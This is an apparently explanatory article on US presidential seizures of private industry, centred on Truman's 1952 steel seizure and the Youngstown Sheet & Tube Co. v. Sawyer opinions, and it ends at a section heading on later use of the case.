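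The biggest confrontation came after the war, when the soft-coal miners struck in April 1946. On May 21 Truman ordered the seizure of the mines under section 9, as the 1943 act had amended it. The new interior secretary, Julius Krug, negotiated directly with the miners' union and its president, John L. Lewis. Their contract raised wages, improved safety rules and created a welfare and retirement fund. The owners were not a party to it. According to Frankfurter's notes, owners generally kept the government's changes after they got their property back, so a temporary seizure could have lasting effects on a business.

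In November 1946 Lewis announced that the union considered the contract terminated. The government obtained a temporary restraining order requiring him to withdraw the notice. He did not, and the miners walked out. The trial judge held Lewis and the union in contempt and fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million.

A private mine owner could hardly have won such an order, because the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes. The union argued that the act applied to this dispute too. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the act to protect strikes by government employees, and that the miners counted as government employees while the government ran the mines. A majority also held that the union had to obey the order until a court set it aside, even if the judge had been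 wrong to issue it.

The Court upheld the fine on Lewis and reduced the union's fine to $700,000, on condition that the union fully comply within five days. Otherwise the union would also owe the other $2.8 million.

### What one mine owner recovered

The Pewee Coal Company sued for compensation over the government's seizure of its mine from May to October 1943. The government argued that it had not taken anything, because the company's managers had kept running the mine. The Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951).

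Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, concluded that the government had actually taken possession of the mines, so the Fifth Amendment required compensation. He noted that the government had required the managers to act as its agents, flown the American flag at every mine, posted signs reading "United States Property!" and appealed to the miners to work for their government.

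Black wrote that the government would ordinarily owe the reasonable value of using the business. Pewee had not asked for that value or tried to prove it, so the Court did not have to decide how to value the use of a going concern. Pewee asked for its operating losses. Black reasoned that whoever runs a business, including the government, is entitled to the profits and has to bear the losses, even if the losses came from a raise that the War Labor Board had ordered.

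Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He did not think the government should cover every loss a business makes during a temporary seizure, since a failing mine might have lost the money anyway. He agreed that the government should pay for extra costs it had imposed.

The company recovered $2,241.26, the part of its loss that the lower court had traced to the government's operation of the mine. Black did not discuss whether Roosevelt had been entitled to seize the mine, which he did eight weeks before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act.

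## The steel dispute of 1952 and Truman's order

When Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, he already held most of the country's railroads under the 1916 statute. He cited no statute for the steel seizure, although Congress had passed three that might have helped him keep steel production going.

### Wages, prices and the strike date

The United Steelworkers of America's contract with the steel companies ran until December 31, 1951. On November 1 the union asked for higher wages and better conditions. The companies offered nothing, and the union planned to strike when the contract ended.

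The two sides could not settle by bargaining alone because the government was controlling wages and prices during the Korean War. On December 22 Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal agency, and asked it to recommend fair terms. The union postponed the strike. A panel of labor, industry and public members held hearings in January and February, and the Board reported on March 20.

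The Wage Stabilization Board recommended raises averaging 13¼ cents an hour in 1952 and another 2½ cents the following January, as well as paid holidays and extra pay for Sunday work. Steelworkers had not had a raise since December 1950, while workers in the automobile, rubber and other industries had received 13 to 17 cents in that time. The union accepted the terms, but the companies rejected them and insisted that any raise come with a large increase in the price of steel.

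Truman gave his version of the arithmetic in a broadcast on the night of April 8, published by the Truman Library (1952):

| Item | Dollars per ton of steel |
|---|---|
| Average profit, 1947 to 1949 | a little over 11 |
| Profit in early 1952 | about 19.50 |
| Price increase the law already guaranteed | almost 3 |
| Cost of the Board's recommendations | 4 to 5 |
| Price increase the companies wanted | 12 |

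By these figures, the companies could have paid the raise and still earned $17 or $18 a ton. Truman said that if he broke the price rules for steel, he could not enforce them for anyone else. He was attacking the companies in this speech, but his price officials used similar figures. Ellis Arnall, the director of price stabilization, told a Senate committee that the industry had earned $1.92 billion in 1951. Under his agency's general rule, the industry could have claimed a price increase only if its earnings had fallen below about $936 million.

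On April 4 the union gave notice that it would strike at 12:01 a.m. on April 9, and the companies began shutting down their furnaces.

### The statutes Truman did not use

The most obvious choice was the Taft-Hartley Act, a labor law that Congress had passed over Truman's veto in 1947. It let the president appoint a board of inquiry into a dangerous strike. After the board reported, the government could ask a court to order the workers to stay on the job for up to 80 days. If there was no agreement by then, the workers voted on the employer's last offer, and after that they could strike.

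Truman objected that the board would need a week or two to report, and the mills would be shut in the meantime. He also noted that the union had already voluntarily waited 99 days. In a letter to the Senate on April 21, he added that an injunction would be unfair to the workers because it would keep them at their old wages after a federal board had recommended a raise. The union agreed with him, and Goldberg, Harris and colleagues argued in *Brief for the United Steelworkers of America, CIO as Amicus Curiae* that Truman's decision not to seek an injunction did not reduce whatever power he had to seize the mills.

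Truman could have appointed a board of inquiry before the last night, which weakens his objection about delay. He had known since December that a strike was likely, and the companies' rejection of the Board's terms made it more likely. His point about the 99 days is stronger, since another 80 days might have ended with the same strike.

A second statute, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, let the president seize a plant if its owner refused or failed to fill a defense order, much as the 1940 draft law had. It was awkward to use against a strike that had not started, because the government would have had to place orders first and then wait for a company to miss one. The section remains in force in amended form.

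The third was section 201 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let the president acquire property for national defense, including the temporary use of a factory. To take real estate, he had to condemn it in court. The government could not make the owner give up possession until it had filed a formal declaration of taking and deposited the compensation it estimated it owed.

The original 1950 act let officials requisition a factory directly and left the owner to sue for payment afterward. In 1951, at the Justice Department's request, Congress replaced that simpler procedure with condemnation. A year later the department told the Supreme Court, in its *Brief for Petitioner*, that condemnation was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the steel crisis.

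The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of section 18 or section 201, but it still relied on them to argue that the steel companies did not need an injunction. It said the companies could sue for compensation because Congress had approved takings for the same purpose, even though Truman had used a different method.

Truman could also have let the companies raise their prices, which required no new legal power. The brief conceded that this might have prevented the strike. Truman told Congress he believed the increases would have wrecked the program for controlling inflation, and that running the mills temporarily was "the least undesirable" course open to him.

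While writing the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, Congress rejected an amendment that would have authorized presidents to make seizures in this kind of emergency. Justice Black later wrote that Congress apparently thought seizure, like compulsory arbitration, would interfere with collective bargaining. Six days after Truman took the mills, Congress temporarily extended a group of emergency statutes and specified that nothing in the extension authorized the seizure of private plants other than public utilities. Truman had not relied on any of those statutes.

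### Executive Order 10340

Truman signed the order on April 8, a few hours before the strike was to begin. It opened with the reasons for the seizure: the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, the fighting in Korea, and the need for steel in weapons, the atomic program and the wider economy. Its claim of authority closely followed the wording of Roosevelt's 1941 order for North American Aviation.

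Truman's order directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of the listed companies' plants, or as many as he thought necessary for national defense, and to keep them running. Sawyer signed possession orders for 74 companies, according to the Truman Library's *Charles Sawyer signs orders directing the 74 steel companies*. He appointed the president of each company as its operating manager for the United States and told the other managers and employees to keep doing their jobs.

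The order left most of the business as it was. Unless Sawyer decided otherwise, existing contracts remained in force and the companies could keep paying dividends and interest. The companies also stayed separate, unlike the railroads under McAdoo. Sawyer was to return a plant when the government no longer needed it for national defense and he had reason to believe that it would keep operating.

The order's important change was to give Sawyer the power to set wages and other terms of employment. He could therefore impose the Board's raise, which the companies would have to pay for out of their own revenue, and its recommendations on union membership.

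The union called off the strike, and steel production stayed high through most of April despite three wildcat strikes. The government soon lifted emergency limits on deliveries of steel for consumer goods and export.

### Truman asks Congress to decide

Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. He called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and offered to cooperate if Congress wanted to handle the dispute another way. He suggested that it might prefer to set its own terms for running the mills or to accept the companies' price demand.

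Truman went further in his April 21 letter and acknowledged that Congress could reject the seizure. But he asked it to pass a law with a better solution if it did, rather than just tell him what not to do.

Members of Congress debated the seizure almost daily. Senator Wayne Morse introduced one bill to create a general seizure procedure and another to return the mills once the companies accepted the Board's terms. Other members introduced at least 22 more bills and resolutions by May 5. The Senate also amended three spending bills to bar the use of their funds for seizures that Congress had not authorized. A broader attempt to cut off all such spending for the rest of the fiscal year failed on April 22.

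None of this had become law when the Supreme Court ruled. Truman had invited Congress to overrule him, but it had neither done so nor approved the seizure. Lincoln and Wilson had both obtained legislation supporting their railroad seizures, but Truman had none, and the 1947 vote counted against him.

### The companies go to court

On the night of the seizure, the companies' lawyers went to Walter Bastian, a federal judge in Washington, who refused to act before the government had been notified. At 11 the next morning, another judge, Alexander Holtzoff, heard their request for a temporary restraining order and denied it. His ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (Holtzoff, 1952) was the government's only victory on the seizure itself.

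The case became more urgent when wage talks under a White House official, John Steelman, broke down on April 15. Sawyer met both sides on April 18 but made no progress. He then said he would consider setting the terms of employment himself, and on April 23 he asked the government's economic stabilization agency to recommend some. The companies, now close to losing the wage dispute by federal order, asked a third judge, David Pine, for a preliminary injunction.

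Pine heard the case on April 24 and 25. At the hearing, U.S. Steel narrowed its request to an injunction stopping Sawyer from changing wages and conditions. Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge, who represented Sawyer, complained that the company wanted the seizure to protect it from a strike without having to give workers a raise.

Baldridge then argued that Truman's power came from Article II, which he said let a president meet any national emergency, in peace or war. Pine asked whether that made the power unlimited if the emergency was great enough. "I suppose if you carry it to its logical conclusion, that is true," Baldridge replied. He named two limits, the ballot box and impeachment. He also agreed that, on the government's view, courts could not review whether there was an emergency.

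Pine tested this with an extreme example, asking whether a court could step in if Truman told Sawyer to take Baldridge into custody and have him executed in the morning. Baldridge said he would have a remedy if a statute protected him, but he could not think of one. Pine reminded him of the Fifth Amendment and gave him the night to consider it. The next day Baldridge cited an 1861 case in which Chief Justice Taney had found Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus unlawful but could not make the army obey.

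Later that morning Baldridge accepted an even broader view of presidential power. Pine asked whether the people, in adopting the Constitution, had limited the powers of Congress and the courts but not those of the president. Baldridge said that this was how the government read Article II.

Baldridge could cite more history than case law. When he pointed to earlier presidential seizures made without a statute, Pine answered that stealing a man's wallet does not set a precedent for stealing wallets. Baldridge also cited the Pewee coal case, but that case concerned only compensation.

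The government tried to limit the damage in a memorandum that reached Pine on April 29, claiming only a power to act in a grave emergency "such as existed here". In the Supreme Court, it expressly denied claiming unlimited power. But its legal theory had not changed much, and it still had to explain why Article II covered this emergency and would not cover the next one.

### Judge Pine's ruling

Baldridge had asked for a week to answer the companies' briefs. Pine was willing to give him time if the government did not change wages while the case was pending, but Baldridge could not promise that. Pine therefore announced his opinion on April 29, only four days after the hearing.

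Courts usually avoid a constitutional question if they can settle a case on other grounds. The government wanted Pine to start by comparing the harm to each side, but he started with the legality of the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Pine (1952) examined the Article II clauses the government relied on and found that none of them gave the president this power, alone or together. He adopted the view of William Howard Taft, a former president and chief justice, who had written in 1916 that presidents have no "undefined residuum of power" to do whatever seems in the public interest.

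Pine also denied that past seizures had changed the law. He wrote that on the government's theory, "several repetitive, unchallenged, illegal acts sanctify those committed thereafter". He rejected the argument that a court could not stop Sawyer because Sawyer was acting for the president.

The government argued that an injunction would cause a disastrous strike. Pine answered that this assumed the union would strike despite the damage, that the Taft-Hartley Act would fail although nobody had tried it, and that Congress would then do nothing. Even if the strike came "with all its awful results", he thought it would hurt the public less than a court's acceptance of unlimited presidential power.

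This is the most debatable part of the opinion. Pine had no evidence that a strike would be harmless, and the companies had not contradicted the government's sworn statements about military needs. His answer makes sense only if the seizure was clearly illegal, as he believed.

Pine refused U.S. Steel's narrower request because an order that only froze wages would have implied that the seizure itself might be valid. He let the company return to its original request and granted the injunction to the other companies.

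### The stay and the Supreme Court

The steelworkers walked out as soon as they heard about the ruling. Pine signed the formal orders on April 30. The government appealed the same day, and the nine judges of the appeals court voted five to four to suspend the injunction long enough for the case to reach the Supreme Court. The next day the same majority refused to attach any conditions to the suspension. The union called off its strike on May 2, after an urgent message from Truman.

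On May 3 the Supreme Court agreed to take the case before the appeals court decided it. The Court kept the mills in government hands but barred Sawyer from changing the terms of employment unless the companies and the union agreed.

Truman had brought the two sides to the White House that morning, and the talks collapsed the following afternoon. The Court's condition probably made a settlement harder, because it gave the companies what U.S. Steel had asked Pine for and left them less reason to compromise while it lasted. Baldridge had warned of this at the hearing, saying that a wage freeze would let the companies "sit tight".

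The justices heard argument on May 12 and 13. John W. Davis, the Democratic candidate for president in 1924, argued for the companies, and Solicitor General Philip Perlman argued for the government. On June 2 the Court ruled against Truman, less than eight weeks after he signed the order.

### The strike after the ruling

The union struck again once the government returned the mills to their owners. On June 10 Truman asked Congress for a law that would let him seize them. Congress asked him to use the Taft-Hartley Act instead, but he did not. The strike lasted 53 days, until the two sides reached an agreement on July 24. The workers got a raise of 16 cents an hour, close to what the Board had recommended in March. The government let the companies raise prices by $5.20 a ton, more than Truman would allow in April but less than half of what they had wanted.

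The strike also tested the predictions of government officials, who had said in sworn statements for the court case that even a short stoppage would endanger the country. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett wrote that 35 percent of the output of one form of steel was going into ammunition, and 80 percent of that ammunition to Korea. Henry Fowler, who ran the National Production Authority, estimated that one week without steel could delay engine and turbine production by as much as a month. Sawyer reported that shipyards had enough steel to finish only 21 of the 98 ships they were building.

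Fowler argued that total steel supplies were a poor guide to whether weapons plants could keep running, because a factory might have to stop for lack of a single alloy or shape. By his reasoning, cutting back on cars and refrigerators might not have kept those plants going, even though direct military and atomic orders took only about 15 percent of the iron and steel that the industry shipped in February 1952.

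Lovett said during the summer that no enemy could have crippled production as the strike had. He had predicted serious damage in April, so he was not a neutral witness. American forces in Korea held their lines through the strike, so the worst fears did not come true. But much of the harm officials had predicted was delay in building ships, aircraft engines and atomic plants, which would not have affected the fighting by July.

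## What the justices decided in the steel case

On June 2, 1952, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave President Truman the power to seize the steel mills. Each of the six justices in the majority wrote an opinion. Hugo Black wrote for the Court, and Felix Frankfurter, William Douglas, Robert Jackson and Harold Burton joined him. Tom Clark agreed only with the result. Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton.

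The justices in the majority gave different reasons, and the differences matter for later presidents. Under Black's reasoning, a president needs a statute to seize a business, however serious the emergency. Most of the others ruled against Truman because Congress had already dealt with the problem, which leaves open whether a president could seize a business when Congress has not.

### The order as lawmaking

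Black argued that Truman's order resembled a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, set rules and authorized an official to make more of them. A president who executes a law carries out Congress's policy in the way Congress has laid down, but Truman's order, Black wrote, "directs that a presidential policy be executed in a manner prescribed by the President". He concluded that this was lawmaking, in which the Constitution allows the president only to recommend and veto bills.

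In Black's view, neither the emergency nor past practice justified the order. The founders had entrusted lawmaking to Congress alone "in both good and bad times". Even if earlier presidents had taken over businesses without permission, that had not taken away Congress's power.

A court can apply this rule without judging how serious an emergency is. But the argument moves quickly from the premise that Congress could have made this policy to the conclusion that the president could not act at all, even though presidents do many things that Congress could regulate and has not.

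*United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), which Black did not discuss, is an awkward precedent for his opinion. In 1909 President William Howard Taft learned that private buyers were rapidly acquiring the government's oil lands. A statute had opened those lands to buyers, but Taft withdrew some of them from sale while he asked Congress for a new law. The Supreme Court upheld the withdrawal.

John W. Davis, who argued for the steel companies in 1952, had helped write the government's brief in the oil case when he was solicitor general. Vinson quoted at length from that brief, in which Davis argued that in some fields a president may act until Congress does. The brief supported Vinson's position only in part, because Davis had also written that a president may not disregard wishes that Congress has expressed.

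Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but said the separation of powers seemed to him "more complicated and flexible" than it might appear from what Black wrote.

### The power to pay

Douglas also considered the seizure legislative, but his reasoning did not depend on how Truman had worded his order. He reasoned that seizure is a sanction, like a fine or a prison term, and that lawmakers must decide when the government may impose sanctions. He also argued that only Congress could authorize a seizure because only Congress could pay for one.

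Douglas accepted that the emergency was serious, that a president can act faster than Congress, and that delay might reduce war production and perhaps lead to deaths. He thought these risks had to be accepted in order to divide power. He wrote that Truman was a "kindly President" who had used seizure to raise wages, but that another president might use it to hold wages down and weaken unions.

Vinson replied that the Fifth Amendment did not prevent the seizure, since the government would have to pay the companies if the seizure was otherwise lawful. That does not answer Douglas's argument, which was about who may commit the government to paying.

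The case of the Civil War steamers is a better objection, because the emergency itself gave army officers the right to take boats that the government then had to pay for. Douglas put such military seizures in "a different category" but did not explain why Congress's control over money mattered less for them.

### Historical gloss

Frankfurter took the history of presidential seizures more seriously than Black did. He thought that how the government has actually worked can show what the Constitution's general phrases mean. A court may treat a presidential practice as a "gloss" on the words "executive Power" if presidents have followed it systematically and without a break, and Congress has long known about it and never questioned it. But he said such a practice cannot replace the Constitution or a statute.

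Frankfurter used the oil case as his model. Before that case reached the Court, presidents had withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times over 80 years, and Congress had gone along with it. Frankfurter found only three seizures comparable to Truman's, all made by Roosevelt between June and December 1941. He left out seizures made after Congress had declared war, because the solicitor general had said the government was not relying on the powers that come with a declared war. He noted that Taft, in the oil case, had been protecting land the government already owned.

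The result depends on which presidential acts a judge counts. Vinson counted a much wider range than Frankfurter, from George Washington's proclamation of neutrality to Roosevelt's occupation of Iceland, and found a continuous tradition of presidential initiative. Frankfurter's comparison is more convincing for a seizure, because many of the acts Vinson listed did not take anyone's property.

A drawback of historical gloss, however past examples are counted, is that a president who repeats a doubtful act often enough without objection from Congress strengthens the legal position of the next president who tries it. But a president facing a new kind of problem has no long practice to cite.

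### What Congress had already chosen

Frankfurter, Burton and Clark gave the most weight to what Congress had done. Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 that allowed presidents to seize businesses, all with limits. Some applied only in wartime, some set a deadline for returning the plant, and some named the agency that would run it. He concluded that Congress thought seizure too drastic a power to grant without conditions.

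Congress left seizure out of the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, by a vote of more than three to one in the House. Senator Robert Taft, who chaired the Senate labor committee, explained that Congress could pass a special law if a strike became a national emergency. He thought the 80 days of a court injunction would give Congress plenty of time to do so.

Frankfurter wrote that Congress, in passing the act, had told the president, "You may not seize." The act contains no such sentence, but he argued that courts regularly read a law in light of its authors' purpose, and that writing this restriction into the text would have been almost offensive. In his view, the Korean War had not changed anything. Truman had asked Congress for other powers and received most of them, but had never asked for this one.

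Burton made a similar argument more briefly. The Taft-Hartley Act covered strikes that, like the steel strike, affected an entire industry and would "imperil the national health or safety". Congress had provided procedures for these emergencies but left out seizure, so that it could decide about seizure itself when such an emergency arose.

Vinson answered that Congress had provided another procedure, the Wage Stabilization Board, through the Defense Production Act, and that the companies had not objected when Truman used it. The board process had also delayed the strike longer than a Taft-Hartley injunction could have. This is a fair defense of Truman's decision not to seek an injunction. But as Burton pointed out, neither procedure gave Truman the power to seize the mills.

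Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. A naval officer acting on the president's instructions seized the *Flying Fish*, which was coming from a French port. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have been able to order such seizures if Congress had said nothing. But Congress had authorized the seizure of only ships sailing to French ports, so the president's instructions did not make this seizure legal.

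Clark decided the steel case by the same rule. When Congress has laid down procedures for a type of crisis, the president has to follow them. One of those procedures, section 18 of the Selective Service Act, allowed the government to seize plants that failed to fill defense orders. Clark complained that the government had never explained why it could not use this section in time. To show how fast such a seizure could be, he noted that the government served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company in Pennsylvania on September 13, 1918, and seized its plant the same day.

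That was one plant, and Truman would have needed to place orders with dozens of companies. But the section did not require the orders to cover a plant's whole output.

### Jackson's three categories

Jackson wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate", depending on whether the president acts with Congress or against it. He described three situations and called the grouping "somewhat over-simplified".

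| Position of Congress | What the president can rely on | How a court should treat the act |
|---|---|---|
| Has authorized the act, expressly or by implication | The president's own powers plus everything Congress can delegate | Presume strongly that it is valid, and put a heavy burden on the challenger |
| Has neither granted nor denied the authority | Only the president's own powers, though Congress may share them or the division may be uncertain | Apply no fixed presumption, since the outcome will probably depend on events more than on theory |
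| Opposes the act, expressly or by implication | The president's own powers minus any that Congress has over the subject | Examine it with caution, and uphold it only if Congress has no power to act on the subject |

**Authorization.** If a court strikes down a presidential action that Congress authorized, this usually means that the whole federal government lacks the power to take it. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would have the strongest presumptions in its favor. He also placed in this category many of the cases that government lawyers like to cite. *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), for example, contains sweeping language about the president's power in foreign affairs, but the president in that case had acted under a statute.

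Jackson used the phrase "zone of twilight" for cases in which Congress has neither granted nor denied the president a power. His example was Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, which the Constitution allows in a rebellion or an invasion, though it does not specify who may order it. Jackson wrote that inaction by Congress may "enable, if not invite" a president to act, "at least as a practical matter". This helps predict what presidents will do, but it is little use to a judge deciding whether they were entitled to do it.

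When a president acts against the will of Congress, Jackson wrote, his power is "at its lowest ebb", but he can still win if the Constitution gives that power to him alone. Jackson illustrated this with two cases about firing officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court ruled that Congress could not stop a president from removing a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it ruled against Roosevelt, who had removed a member of the Federal Trade Commission contrary to Congress's policy. For Jackson, the cases differed in whether Congress had any say over the office.

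Jackson then classified the steel seizure by elimination. The government admitted that Congress had not authorized it. Congress had not been silent on the subject either, because the Selective Service Act, the Defense Production Act and the Taft-Hartley Act already covered it. Truman had chosen a method inconsistent with all three laws.

That left the category in which a president acts against the will of Congress. To uphold the order, the Court would have had to rule that seizing strikebound industries was "within his domain and beyond control by Congress". Truman himself did not believe that, and had told the Senate in April that Congress could reject the seizure if it wished. His statement was politically sensible, but it conceded that Congress had control over the seizure, which was the deciding question under Jackson's test.

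### The commander in chief and emergencies

The government argued that Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own constitutional authority, and that this gave him the power to secure steel for them. Jackson could think of no doctrine more "sinister and alarming". Presidents have wide freedom in foreign affairs, so the doctrine would let them gain power over industry at home whenever they liked by sending troops abroad.

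Jackson did not need to decide whether Korea was legally a war, because the Constitution makes Congress responsible for supplying the armed forces either way. He also cited the Third Amendment, which allows the army to house soldiers in private homes during a war only as prescribed by law. If the president needs Congress's permission even to house troops this way in wartime, being commander in chief can hardly give him a general right to take whatever the army finds useful.

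Justice Jackson would give presidents the "widest latitude" when they used force against the outside world, but not when they turned it inward because of a lawful dispute between companies and workers. The line between the two can be hard to draw. The steel seizure had a partly military purpose, since some of the steel was going into ammunition for Korea, but Jackson treated it as domestic because the order controlled American steel companies.

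The government's remaining argument was that a president must be able to meet an emergency. Jackson answered that the framers knew about emergencies but provided for only one exceptional power, suspending habeas corpus. He suspected they also knew that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

Jackson then compared three countries. Germany's constitution after the First World War let its president suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement. Governments of all political views used this power, more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. In France, only parliament could grant emergency powers, and it could end them. Britain fought both world wars under very broad emergency powers, but Parliament had created them and could dismiss the ministers who used them. Jackson admitted that this experience might not settle whether a government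 should have emergency powers, but he concluded that they are compatible with freedom only if someone other than the executive controls them.

Jackson thought that in the United States, Congress already provided for emergencies by passing statutes in advance. That works only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen. In others, a president has to ask Congress for a quick decision or act in the "zone of twilight", where his authority is uncertain. Jackson acknowledged that a court could not solve this problem by itself. If Congress failed to deal with a crisis, he wrote, only Congress could "prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

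### The seizure Jackson had defended

The government's main precedent was Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of North American Aviation, which Jackson had publicly defended as attorney general. In a long footnote, he now listed the differences:

- North American had binding contracts to supply the government, and the government had not claimed to have any with the steel companies.
- The plant contained government-owned machinery and unfinished goods, which strikers were keeping workers from reaching.
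- The owners had all but consented to the seizure.
- The 1941 strikers had broken a labor agreement, and national union leaders supported the seizure, while the steel dispute was "loyal, lawful, but regrettable".
- Congress had authorized the seizure of plants that refused government orders, so taking this one was consistent with its policy.

Jackson added that even if the 1941 seizure were a precedent, he would not let his own "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge.

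The owners' consent and the government's property inside the plant are real differences. The argument about Congress's policy is much weaker, because North American had not refused an order. Jackson said only that the company might have objected "on technical grounds". Yet he counted the 1948 version of the same law against Truman, who, like Roosevelt, had not met its conditions. The biggest change between the two seizures was in Congress's position, because of its refusal in 1947.

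### The dissent

Vinson thought his colleagues had overlooked the danger. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea. Since the war began, Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid to allies. Military products were using 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steels. The companies had not contradicted the government's sworn statements about the danger.

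Vinson's legal argument was that Truman had been executing the laws. Congress had ordered a military buildup and a program to control inflation. A strike would have damaged the buildup, and the price increase the companies wanted would have damaged the inflation program. Truman took the mills to save both. Vinson wrote that no statute prohibited this and that a president responsible for a whole body of laws needs some freedom in how he carries them out. He accused the majority of reducing the president to a messenger boy who could respond to a disaster only by sending a message to Congress.

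This argument's weakness is that it supports almost any method. Congress had also passed laws on handling strikes and taking property, and Truman had to execute those too.

Vinson's history has a similar problem. Jackson's footnotes show that Roosevelt relied on statutes in two of Vinson's examples of presidential initiative, the 1933 bank holiday and the 1940 exchange of old destroyers for British bases. In the destroyer deal, Roosevelt even left out certain small boats because his lawyers advised him that Congress had prohibited their transfer.

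Two older Supreme Court cases gave Vinson better support, but Adler (2002) argues in *The Steel Seizure Case and Inherent Presidential Power* that they supported him less than he thought. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Court approved the assignment of a federal marshal to protect a justice, although no statute specifically provided for it. The Court also relied on a law that gave marshals the same powers as local sheriffs. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railroad strike. Adler argues that this decision recognized the government's right to seek a court order and gave the president no power to make law. The president did not take over a business in either case.

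Vinson made a stronger argument when he stressed that the seizure was temporary and that Truman had left the final decision to Congress. He compared the seizure to a court's stay because it preserved Congress's programs until Congress could act.

This is a serious argument for a short seizure when Congress cannot meet. But Congress was in session in April 1952, and Truman's order had no end date, so the seizure would continue if Congress did nothing. If Congress passed a law to end it, the president could veto that law. Truman's promise to respect Congress's wishes would not bind a later president.

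Adler describes an older tradition in which an official who breaks the law in an emergency has no legal protection unless Congress agrees that it was necessary. Silence from Congress therefore counts against the president. In 1807, after a British warship attacked the American ship *Chesapeake* while Congress was in recess, President Thomas Jefferson spent money that Congress had not appropriated. He then asked Congress to approve the spending, and it did.

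Frankfurter expressly left open whether a president could seize property for a short, fixed period if the seizure ended automatically unless Congress approved it.

### Counting the votes on emergency power

Lawyers still argue about how many justices rejected an inherent presidential power to seize property in an emergency. The table shows each justice's position on a seizure in an emergency that Congress had not dealt with.

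| Justice | Joined the Court's opinion? | Could a president act in an emergency if Congress was silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Wrote it | No |
| Douglas | Yes | No, unless Congress ratified the seizure later; he set aside seizures during military operations |
| Frankfurter | Yes | Did not decide |
| Burton | Yes | Did not decide for an invasion or a threatened attack |
| Jackson | Yes | Perhaps, in the zone of twilight, but he rejected a general emergency power |
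| Clark | No | Yes, depending on how grave the emergency was |
| Vinson | No, dissented | Yes, at least until Congress acted |
| Reed | No, dissented | Yes, with Vinson |
| Minton | No, dissented | Yes, with Vinson |

Tanenhaus (1956), in *The Supreme Court and Presidential Power*, counted two justices, Black and Douglas, who would limit presidents to powers that the Constitution or a statute specifically grants. The other seven, he wrote, preferred not to rule out every use of inherent power. That count is right, but only four of the seven, Clark and the three dissenters, said that such a power exists, and Clark still voted against Truman. Frankfurter and Burton left the question undecided.

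Jackson's position is the hardest to classify. His category for cases in which Congress has been silent assumes that a president may sometimes act without Congress. But he also wrote that an inherent emergency power "either has no beginning or it has no end", and that he saw no need for the Court to recognize one. For that category, he probably had in mind cases like Lincoln's, in which the Constitution mentions a power without saying who holds it. Seizing a factory is not such a case, so counting him as a supporter of emergency seizures would go well beyond what he wrote.

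The opposite reading also has some support. Adler stresses that the Court's opinion, which five justices joined, rejected the claim of an inherent emergency power. The opinion makes no exception for emergencies. But three of the five, Frankfurter, Jackson and Burton, wrote separately and based their votes on what Congress had done. Frankfurter said explicitly that he was not considering what a president could do if there were no legislation on the subject.

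Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that the five justices who wrote concurring opinions all denied that a president can seize private property when Congress has prohibited it by statute. Black's rule leads to the same result, which makes six votes. No majority supported a presidential power to seize property when Congress is silent, and apart from Black's opinion, no majority rejected it either.

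### Telling silence from opposition

Much therefore depends on whether Congress was silent or opposed, and critics say courts cannot reliably tell the two apart. For example, Tanenhaus called it "debatable" whether Congress had meant to prohibit the steel seizure. Congress had considered allowing such seizures and decided against it, but it had never passed a law forbidding them.

Jackson and Vinson drew opposite conclusions from the same statutes. Congress had allowed the seizure of plants that failed to fill defense orders. Jackson took this as a sign that Congress had settled when seizures were allowed and did not want others. Vinson thought that if Congress was willing to allow seizures in less serious situations, it could hardly have meant to forbid one that was essential to national defense.

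The oil case further weakens the majority's reasoning. A statute had expressly opened the land to buyers, which looks more like opposition than anything Congress did about steel. Yet the Court treated Congress's long failure to object to earlier withdrawals as consent. If judges can read silence as consent in one case and find opposition without an explicit ban in another, they may be choosing the category to fit a conclusion they have already reached.

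Frankfurter gave the best reply. He argued that a court may reasonably ask what a general law implies about a problem Congress never considered, but should not find in some other law a power that Congress debated and decided to withhold. A judge can check the record of the debates to see whether Congress considered the power. The 1947 record was unusually clear, because members had voted on a seizure power and Taft had said what Congress would do instead in an emergency.

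A failed amendment is not always such clear evidence of what Congress wanted. When the Senate debated Connally's seizure proposal in 1941, some opponents said that Roosevelt already had the power. A court that treated their votes as opposition to seizures would have misread them. Members also vote against amendments because of the wording or the timing, or to get the rest of a bill passed. Frankfurter's test therefore works best when a law's sponsors explained why they were leaving a power out, as they did in 1947. It cannot settle a case about a power that Congress has never debated.

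## How courts have used the steel case since 1952

Justice Jackson wrote only for himself in the steel case, but the Supreme Court later adopted his three categories as its usual way of judging whether presidents have exceeded their powers. It first based a decision on them in 1981. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote that opinion, had been Jackson's law clerk in the spring of 1952.

### Working out where Congress stands

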